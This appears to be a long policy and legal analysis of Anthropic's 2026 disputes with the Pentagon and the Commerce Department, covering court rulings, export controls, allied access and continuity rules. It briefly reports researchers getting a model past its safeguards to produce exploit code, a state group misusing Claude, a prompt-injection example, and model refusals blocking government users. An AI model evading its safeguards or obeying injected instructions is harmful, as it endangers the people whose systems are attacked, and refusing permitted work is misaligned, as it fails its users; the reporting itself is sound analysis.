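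The majority then found that the facts met the definition. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to block tasks it wants to prevent. On more than one occasion, those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. The judges said they owed the Pentagon more deference than usual because these were assessments of national security.

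Anthropic's constitutional arguments also failed. On due process, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to contest them. The court also rejected the First Amendment claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for arguing that the government should regulate AI more. On this view, Anthropic was free to express its opinions about autonomous weapons but had no right to sell to a customer whose terms it wouldn't accept.

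Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority but reached the opposite conclusion, that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

Her reading of the list is familiar in American law, where courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by the specific items before it. If a museum bans "scratching, defacing or otherwise touching" its paintings, a guard who straightens one has arguably not broken the rule. Read this way, "otherwise manipulate" covers acts of the same kind as sabotage and the malicious insertion of code. Anthropic's conduct was close to the opposite of deception, because it had put its two prohibitions in a contract and defended them in the newspapers.

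Henderson also looked at the Act's history and read the Act as aimed at hostile actors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

She also objected to the consequences of defining manipulation as mere control. Under that definition, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. A statute about hidden threats would then apply most clearly to the companies that were most open about their terms. In May, Henderson had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

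The broad phrase "any person" supports the majority's reading, as does Congress's choice to attach "maliciously" to only one of the four verbs. But the word "otherwise" ties manipulation to the acts listed before it, and if the majority's definition is right, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage at all. Henderson's reading seems more natural for a law about supply chain security, though the majority's is not absurd.

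### The opposite result in California

Anthropic challenged the other statute, section 3252 of title 10, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. The two laws look alike but differ in wording that matters here.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last verb in the list | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary, for national security systems | The head of any executive agency |
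| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for the Pentagon | Lost, 27 August 2026 | Won 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. The main exception was its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term. Hegseth was also required to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed none. The government conceded that no statute authorised his order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic. In the litigation, the Justice Department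 described the designation far more narrowly than Hegseth had. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, and even as a general tool for writing software for military systems.

Lin's First Amendment ruling is hard to reconcile with the one in Washington. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence was mostly the government's statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in a post, and Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk in the months when the disagreement was private. The government answered that it would have acted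 the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence, and pointed out that it went on negotiating after Amodei's public statement. Lin thought the continued talks showed the reverse, because officials who feared sabotage would not have kept trying to sign a contract with the company.

Lin also found a breach of due process. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court said the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a security risk, unless there is real urgency. She saw no urgency in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon decided when to install each new version of Claude, and a conversation with Anthropic would have cleared up Michael's mistake about a remote shutdown.

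The two courts also viewed Claude's refusals to government users and the questioned military operation differently. The California court said that the CDC's problem concerned only the commercial model and that Anthropic resolved it. It also said that the dispute over the operation involved only a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and that Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit took these events as grounds for reasonable doubt about the product. The courts split partly because the statutes differ, but probably more because one was willing to defer to the Pentagon further than the other.

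Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it may not forbid those contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other work. The president's order to the rest of the government was also unlawful.

Both cases may continue. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take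 the case, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in the executive's favour. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) were only partly right when they confidently predicted on 2 March, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, that the designation would not survive in court, since half of it still stands.

### Is a use restriction a security risk?

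Whatever the statutes mean, the Pentagon's underlying worry deserves an answer of its own. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. It argued that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology "can create an operational risk even without an intent to sabotage" (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

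1. A model with restrictions may fail to do something that a commander needs.
2. The commander can't know in advance when that will happen.
3. It may happen when there is no time to switch to something else.
4. A supplier that can cause such a failure is a security risk, whatever its motives.
5. Nothing short of excluding the supplier will remove the risk.

The usual objection is that an openly stated contract term is not sabotage. The reply is usually that commanders cannot plan around a tool whose performance is uncertain, and that why it failed matters little to them. Each argument is stronger against some of the premises than others.

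A restricted model can refuse a commander partway through a task if the restriction comes from training, but not if it exists only in a contract. The two disputed prohibitions were only contract terms, so if an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic's only remedy would have been a legal claim afterwards. The "any lawful use" clause would not have removed refusals that come from training, because signing a contract does not change a model's weights. The government more or less admitted this in court when it said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other opaque AI model.

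A company that objects strongly to a use is more likely to train its models to avoid it, so a restriction in the contract may indicate how the model will behave. That is a reason to test the model more thoroughly on the restricted tasks. Testing would also help with competitors' models, since their developers train them to refuse some requests too.

The Pentagon's case is most convincing in its premise about uncertainty. The term "mass surveillance of Americans" can be hard to apply. Suppose intelligence officers are hunting for a foreign agent inside the United States and want Claude to search 200,000 phone records for the agent's contacts. Nearly all the records belong to innocent Americans, but the search has one target. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the contract allows the search, and the officers may have only an hour. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's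 leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If they did tell him that, no commander could be expected to accept the arrangement. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say over operations beyond its usage policy, though granting exceptions by telephone would come close to having such a say in practice.

An open restriction is still easier to plan around than a hidden one. Ukraine's drone boats failed because their operators were wrong about where Starlink's coverage ended, and with an accurate map they would not have made the attempt. Careful drafting can make a contract's limits similarly clear, with worked examples, exceptions agreed in advance, and a rule that the government's reading prevails in an emergency and disputes are settled later. The "any lawful use" clause still requires interpretation,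 because someone has to decide what is lawful, but the decision falls to the government's own lawyers, whom a commander can reach at night.

The time the military would have to switch models depends more on the alternatives than on the restriction. When Claude had no rival on classified networks, a sudden refusal could have left analysts with nothing comparable, but Claude now has competitors there. If the military knows that a task is forbidden, it can also assign the task to another model months ahead. A restriction is more dangerous if the company runs the model on its own servers, because the company could suspend the account within minutes of deciding that the customer had broken the terms.

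The motive behind a disruption doesn't change the harm, but it matters a great deal for prevention. A soldier whose radio goes dead is in the same danger whether the cause is an enemy agent or a licensing dispute. But a customer can read a contract term, negotiate over it and walk away, and it can't do that with a back door it doesn't know about. That is why governments need special powers against saboteurs but can usually deal with difficult suppliers by buying from someone else.

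Ignoring motives also makes the category very wide. Under the majority's definitions, a mapping company that bars the use of its data in weapons might qualify as a supply chain risk, and so might a software company whose licence covers only 500 users, because both decline to allow some use of their product. The only real limits would then be the findings that the government's measure is necessary and that no less intrusive one is available, and those limits are weak if judges defer to the Pentagon on both.

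There is one good argument for the last premise, that only exclusion is enough. If the Pentagon had just stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude would have remained in Palantir's software and other products the Pentagon was still paying for. Section 4713 covers subcontractors, unlike an ordinary decision not to renew a contract. The California court was unpersuaded, partly because Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and partly because ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

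The Pentagon could also have told Palantir to use a different model. That would have addressed the operational concern at far less cost to Anthropic. After the designation, Anthropic heard from more than a hundred alarmed business customers, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Uncertainty about performance is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and perhaps to require its contractors to do the same. It is a much weaker reason to put a company that stated its terms openly in the same legal category as a saboteur, although the D.C. Circuit allows this for now.

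## When the government itself orders a service cut off

A company's own government can order it to stop providing a service that it is able and willing to continue. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had called Anthropic a security risk, partly because the company might withhold its model.

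### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

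At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

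That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Reuters later saw a copy and reported, in a story carried by the Miami Herald (2026), that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

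On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie 2026). He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. By Anthropic's figures, the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme were still waiting for access when Fable returned.

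### Export law and a running service

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology that has military uses. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also notify one company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

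Those letters dealt with equipment that crosses a border, whereas Fable stays on a server while users send it questions and get text back. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no underlying technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the new position unprecedented. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

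The letter also covered far more people than one of the rules Lutnick cited, a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries. A nurse in Norway lost access even though she is not a military intelligence user and Norway is not on the list. Lutnick also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

There are two ways to defend the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build, say, a hacking tool. He thought this order, unlike the Pentagon's designation, had at least a plausible legal framework. The other defence is that access to the service gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access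 to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States still exclude finished programs.

An order to withhold hacking help from users in China would probably have fitted the law reasonably well, but a ban on all use by foreigners is much harder to justify under it. The one customer that sued dropped its case when access came back, so no court has decided the matter and the government can still claim the power. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global (2026)). He was referring to developers that don't follow the voluntary review process in the president's executive order of 2 June.

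### Who lost the models, and what they could do about it

Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that some companies' work stopped partway through a task.

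However, the models had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on them heavily. Most could go back to an older Claude model or use a competitor's, so the outage was probably tolerable for them. It was worse for security teams using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, since Anthropic considered it better at this than any other model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but nobody has published a measurement of the damage. The case is therefore good evidence that the US government can cut off its allies, but not of how much harm this would do. The same order against a model that hospitals had built into their work over two years would do far more harm.

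Customers had almost no remedy. Suing Anthropic would have been pointless, because service contracts normally excuse a provider that stops service to comply with the law. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government instead. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the statute allows (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)).

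Even if Legion had continued, it would have been limited mainly to constitutional claims and the claim that officials had no such power at all. This is because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. Compensation was also unlikely. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a company after the government took its supplier's whole output of steel plate during the First World War. A hospital in Leeds would have had an even weaker case, since foreign organisations outside the United States generally can't claim rights under the US Constitution.

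Ordinary planning for supplier risk missed this kind of loss because it focuses on the supplier. On 12 June, it would not have helped a bank to have checked Anthropic's finances, negotiated refunds for downtime or arranged to reach Claude through two different clouds. Anthropic was solvent, the law excused the downtime, and the order applied to the model wherever it ran. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the provider can't repair such a failure, however good its engineers are.

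A customer needs to count the governments it depends on as well as the suppliers, because two American models from different companies on different clouds still depend on one government. In June a second American supplier would have been enough to maintain service, since the order named only Anthropic's models. But Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another American developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

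### Was the order justified?

The government had good reason to worry about hackers using these models. In September 2025 Anthropic had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Fable's underlying model was much more capable, and only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If a trusted company showed officials a way around the safeguards, each day the model stayed online gave hostile users more time to find it too.

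Speed and secrecy also make sense in such a case. If the Commerce Department had announced a two-week consultation, it would have told attackers that a flaw existed and given them two weeks to use it. A company can restore a model as soon as the problem is solved, but no one can undo a foreign intelligence service's knowledge of a vulnerability. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. The United States has no law for recalling an unsafe model, so export controls were the quickest tool available. They apply to foreigners by design, and the shutdown was worldwide because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

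This is a strong argument for switching Fable off for a few days while experts checked the report, but a less convincing defence of what actually happened. Anthropic later tested the technique on other models. Less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. If older models could do the same thing, the order left the danger in place. Anthropic has an interest in these test results, but it also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

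It is also hard to see why a flaw in Fable's safeguards justified withdrawing Mythos. Mythos users already had the abilities the safeguards were meant to block, and Anthropic had chosen those users for defensive work. A report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos would explain the decision better, but Tech Policy Press notes that the report relies on a single source.

Critics objected even more to how the government decided. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear and fair rules. The Commerce Department published no criteria, so no other developer could tell what kind of flaw would bring a similar letter. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedy for those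 it finds. A rule could preserve the speed the government needs by allowing a short emergency suspension, then require it to show evidence within, say, five days.

The objection about allies is even stronger. Kessler confirmed that the letter did not go through the formal review in which the State, Defense and Energy departments consider export licences, so the officials who deal with allies had no guaranteed say. The order made no exception for allied governments, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The government could have shared information with London without making it public. When exemptions came, Anthropic restored Mythos to American organisations. A British engineer at an American power company on the list could use it, but engineers at a British power company could not.

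R Street, a free-market think tank, objects more generally that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is true of open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but not of a model that runs only on the provider's servers, since Anthropic cut off access to Fable worldwide within hours.

### What an ally is owed

An ally such as Britain can demand little. Britain has excellent AI researchers but no frontier developer of its own, because Google DeepMind, founded in London, belongs to the American company Alphabet. Its largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

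The developer must obey its home government, and it owes a foreign customer only what the contract requires. A promise of thirty days' notice gives the customer little protection if a government order takes effect the same evening. The developer can still help customers move to another model and tell them in advance which governments have power over it.

The United States has no general treaty duty to keep supplying its allies with AI. The North Atlantic Treaty commits members to assist any member that suffers an armed attack, and to build up their defences through "self-help and mutual aid", but it does not oblige them to let a company export a product. The United States has security-of-supply arrangements with Britain and other allies, under which each side helps the other get priority for defence orders. These arrangements are not legally binding and were written with physical defence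 goods in mind.

The ally is still responsible for protecting its own people and keeping its essential services running. If a hospital system fails because of an order from Washington, a British minister has to explain the failure to Parliament but cannot repair the system, and only officials who answer to American voters can reverse the order.

The terms have kept changing since June. Before NATO's summit in July, only a few countries, including Britain, could initially evaluate Mythos (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). The administration then asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, but had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days later, the administration still had not published its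 rules for frontier models, and it was unclear whether they restricted sharing with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### Would access guarantees have worked?

Allied politicians and researchers have proposed four main answers to this dependence. They would have done very different amounts of good in June.

| Answer | Effect in June 2026 | What would remain exposed |
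|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees between governments | Named allied agencies keep Mythos, if Washington honours the promise | Most companies and the public |
| Hosting in the ally's own data centres | None, unless the ally holds a copy of the model | Updates and new chips |
| Open-weight fallback | Most work continues, with a weaker model | The most advanced cyber defence |
| Pooled regional computing | None, because most of it did not exist yet | Access to a good model |

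An access guarantee would include published criteria for cutting a model off, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier state broke the guarantee. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron discussed a version in which "trusted partners" in allied countries would have access to the most advanced models (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)).

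A general exception for British citizens would have failed on 12 June because Anthropic couldn't identify them, but an exception for named institutions could have worked. The 26 June exemption used such a list, and it let Anthropic restore service to the American organisations on it. If Britain's cyber security agency and its main hospital networks had been on a list agreed in advance, they might have lost access for hours instead of weeks.

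Better identification of users has a drawback for allies, though. The June order also hurt American customers, which gave the administration a reason to end it quickly. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would complain.

Satellite navigation is a good test of whether allies believe such promises. The US military built GPS and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. In 1996 the US government promised to end this within a decade. It did so in May 2000, but only after showing that it could instead deny the signal to a particular region. Nearly two years later, European governments approved funding for Galileo, their own system. The European Commission had argued openly that Europe might one day need to act without American support, and the improved GPS signal did not remove that concern. But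 European governments also wanted jobs and better accuracy, so their decision doesn't prove that they distrusted the United States.

Europeans never stopped using GPS. Most phones now combine its signals with those of Europe's Galileo, and in 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make the systems compatible. Allies evidently found the American service useful without fully trusting it, and they would probably treat guarantees of AI access the same way. Those guarantees would be more believable if breaking them carried a penalty, such as compensation paid to the ally. Macron asked Trump to share the best models and announced more money for French AI in case he didn't (Newsday, 2026).

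Building a European equivalent would be harder this time. A navigation satellite is useful for more than a decade, while a frontier model can fall behind within a year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. They conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to independent frontier models.

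### Hosting, open weights and shared computing

Domestic hosting alone would have changed nothing in June. The order covered any transfer of the models to a foreign person, so running Fable in a London data centre would still have required a licence. If Britain had held its own copy, as the Pentagon does of Claude Gov, it could have kept using the model, but it would still have needed American permission for the next version, and perhaps for passing the copy to another user. The chips would also have been American. A survey by the Center for a New American Security found that national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

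Open-weight models would have helped most. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) had argued in March that a government holding a model's weights can't lose the model through a vendor's decision. The same is true of an order from the vendor's government. A hospital that used Fable to summarise patient notes could have continued with a slightly worse model on local computers if its staff had already practised the switch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimated that such national capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

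The gap is larger in cyber defence. In July the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated corporate network, it completed a full attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. On a test of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on an average of about twenty. The difference would be noticeable to a defender who needs to find flaws before a well-equipped attacker does.

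Open weights bring political problems too. The most capable ones are Chinese, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of renting access from a hosting company. Governments would also need suitable hardware, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3.

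Pooling could make that hardware affordable for smaller countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the shutdown that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nine days before Lutnick's letter, the European Commission had presented plans to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Neither plan would have provided a model, so pooled computing is mainly useful for running open-weight models. The members would also need to agree whose work gets priority, because an order like the one in June would make them all need the shared computers at once.

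A regional pool can also exclude its members' allies. Britain spent about £1.2 billion on Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, while it belonged to the EU. After it left, it lost access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments and armed forces.

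## What continuity requires and who provides it

Continuity means keeping a function running, or restoring it within a tolerable time, after a provider fails, refuses to continue or has to stop. It differs from availability, the share of time a service is up, and from control, the power to stop or change the service.

A service can have excellent availability and still leave its customer with poor continuity. A model that is up 99.99 percent of the time is down for less than an hour a year. But if the provider can withdraw it at a day's notice and a replacement takes six months, the customer could go months without the service. A planning office whose AI tool breaks down every week may have better continuity than that customer if its staff can do the work by hand.

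Availability is also an average. A service at 99.5 percent is down for about 44 hours a year, which could mean seven minutes a day or a single outage of nearly two days. Staff officers drafting reports could tolerate either pattern, but both would be unacceptable to a missile watch team that can tolerate only two minutes of downtime.

Control doesn't guarantee continuity either, because a government that holds its own copy of a model can still lose the computers it runs on.

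### The assurance clause in NSPM-11

The main American rule on control is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also ensure that no one outside the government can materially change the system without federal knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* describes this as a ban on kill switches, with contract termination as the backstop.

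It is unclear whether a promise from the provider is enough. The word "capability" in the clause suggests that the provider must be technically unable to interfere, but the mention of contractual clauses suggests that a promise not to interfere may be enough. The strict reading would rule out almost everything the Pentagon uses, because Amazon's staff can always turn off Amazon's servers. The lenient reading would accept a model on the developer's own servers as long as the developer promised to leave it on, which is weak protection in a serious dispute. Agencies will probably require technical separation from the model's developer and accept written promises from the cloud company.

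The clause also doesn't settle whether a use restriction "prevents use". A refusal trained into the model arguably does, but the developer built it in before delivery and the government accepted the product. In Nguyen and Horowitz's view, the memo settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are acceptable.

A company can comply with the clause and still go bankrupt, suffer a long outage or decline to supply the next version. The clause would not have prevented the June 2026 shutdown either, because the US government ordered it. NSPM-11 asks agencies to test AI systems for availability but sets no uptime figure or time limit for restoring service.

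The memorandum also does not bind companies directly. Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Until an agency does so, a provider has only the duties in its existing contract.

### What a provider would have to hand over

To meet the strict version of the clause, a model developer would have to give the government everything it needs to run the model alone:

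- the weights, installed on computers that the developer can't reach
- the software that runs the weights, without any licence check that has to contact the developer
- the administrator accounts and encryption keys
- the filters and standing instructions around the model, since a change to these can alter its behaviour as much as a change to the weights
- instructions and test results good enough for someone else to reinstall it
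- a licence that continues if the contract ends in a dispute

Claude Gov appears to have met most of the technical requirements before the clause existed, since Anthropic could not see or alter a deployed copy. Whether the Pentagon could lawfully have kept using that copy indefinitely without Anthropic's agreement depends on licence terms that neither side has published.

Companies at the other layers of the AI stack would also have to hand something over. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) points out that taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The government could therefore hold copies of every model in Maven and still lose access to the platform. To prevent this, it would need an installable copy of Palantir's software and people outside the company who know how to run it.

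### Updates and safety fixes

Required updates don't conflict with the clause if the government approves them, but approval takes time. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain phrasing makes a model ignore its instructions and reveal documents it has read. The developer can fix its commercial service that night, but the government's copy remains vulnerable until the developer delivers a new version and the government tests it. If testing takes two weeks, military users remain exposed for two weeks after ordinary customers are protected.

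Skipping approval is also risky, because a safety fix can remove something that users need. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. If a similar filter arrived overnight on a military network, a team defending that network might find that it could no longer use the model for its work, even though the developer had meant to make the system safer.

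A sensible contract would let the provider mark a fix as urgent, give the agency a fixed number of days to test it, and require that the previous version stay available in case the new one fails. It would also specify who bears the risk if the agency rejects a fix. NSPM-11 doesn't define "materially", so the contract also needs to specify which kinds of change are material. Replacing the weights is clearly a material change, unlike replacing a broken disk, but a security patch to the software that runs the model could be either.

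### The duty to terminate

NSPM-11 also directs agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts under which the company is only a subcontractor. The wording suggests that one refusal is not enough to end a contract, though the agency decides what counts as a pattern.

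An agency can terminate a contract for convenience, when it no longer wants the work, or for default, when the company has failed to perform. The government normally pays for work already done if it terminates for convenience, but a company that defaults may have to cover the extra cost of buying from someone else.

The rule itself creates a continuity problem, because an agency that fears losing a supplier would have to drop it. The memo addresses this with waivers, which let an agency head keep using the company for up to a year where national security requires it. The agency head must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The one-year limit is in effect an official guess at the longest acceptable replacement time. A year seems reasonable for replacing a model, judging by the Pentagon's move away from Claude, but it could be too short for a cloud service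 that hundreds of other systems run on.

### What the published contracts say

Most of what the public knows about the Pentagon's AI contracts comes from documents that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, covering the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

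All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon may brief the companies on its missions, threats and plans. The companies brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and on where the technology is heading. Their staff also take part in simulated crises, and the companies forecast the risks of their upcoming models so that the Pentagon can avoid "strategic surprise". This exchange could help continuity if a company used it to warn that it was about to retire a model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

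In an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to place its own engineers with military units, potentially including combatant commands, to help install and use its models. Engineers on site who know the system can shorten an outage considerably. But they work for OpenAI, which could recall them in a dispute, so the military still needs to train its own staff.

The Intercept mentions no uptime guarantee, notice period or duty to keep serving during a dispute. Such terms may exist under the government's redactions, which cover the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The 2025 deals were prototype agreements, which fall outside most ordinary procurement rules, so any duty of continuity has to be in their own text. The companies' May 2026 agreements for classified networks are even harder to judge. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon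 had released virtually no details of their terms.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the language. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to provide one.

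### How long it took to replace Claude

The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the best public evidence of how long it takes to replace a frontier model in a military system. President Trump announced a six-month phase-out on 27 February 2026, and a Pentagon order in March gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Stopping use at once was not practical. Futurism's *Killer Claude* reports that news of Claude's role in choosing targets in Iran came out within hours of the president's ban.

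The model was hard to replace mainly because people had built other things on top of it. Palantir had to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its own software, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition for operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

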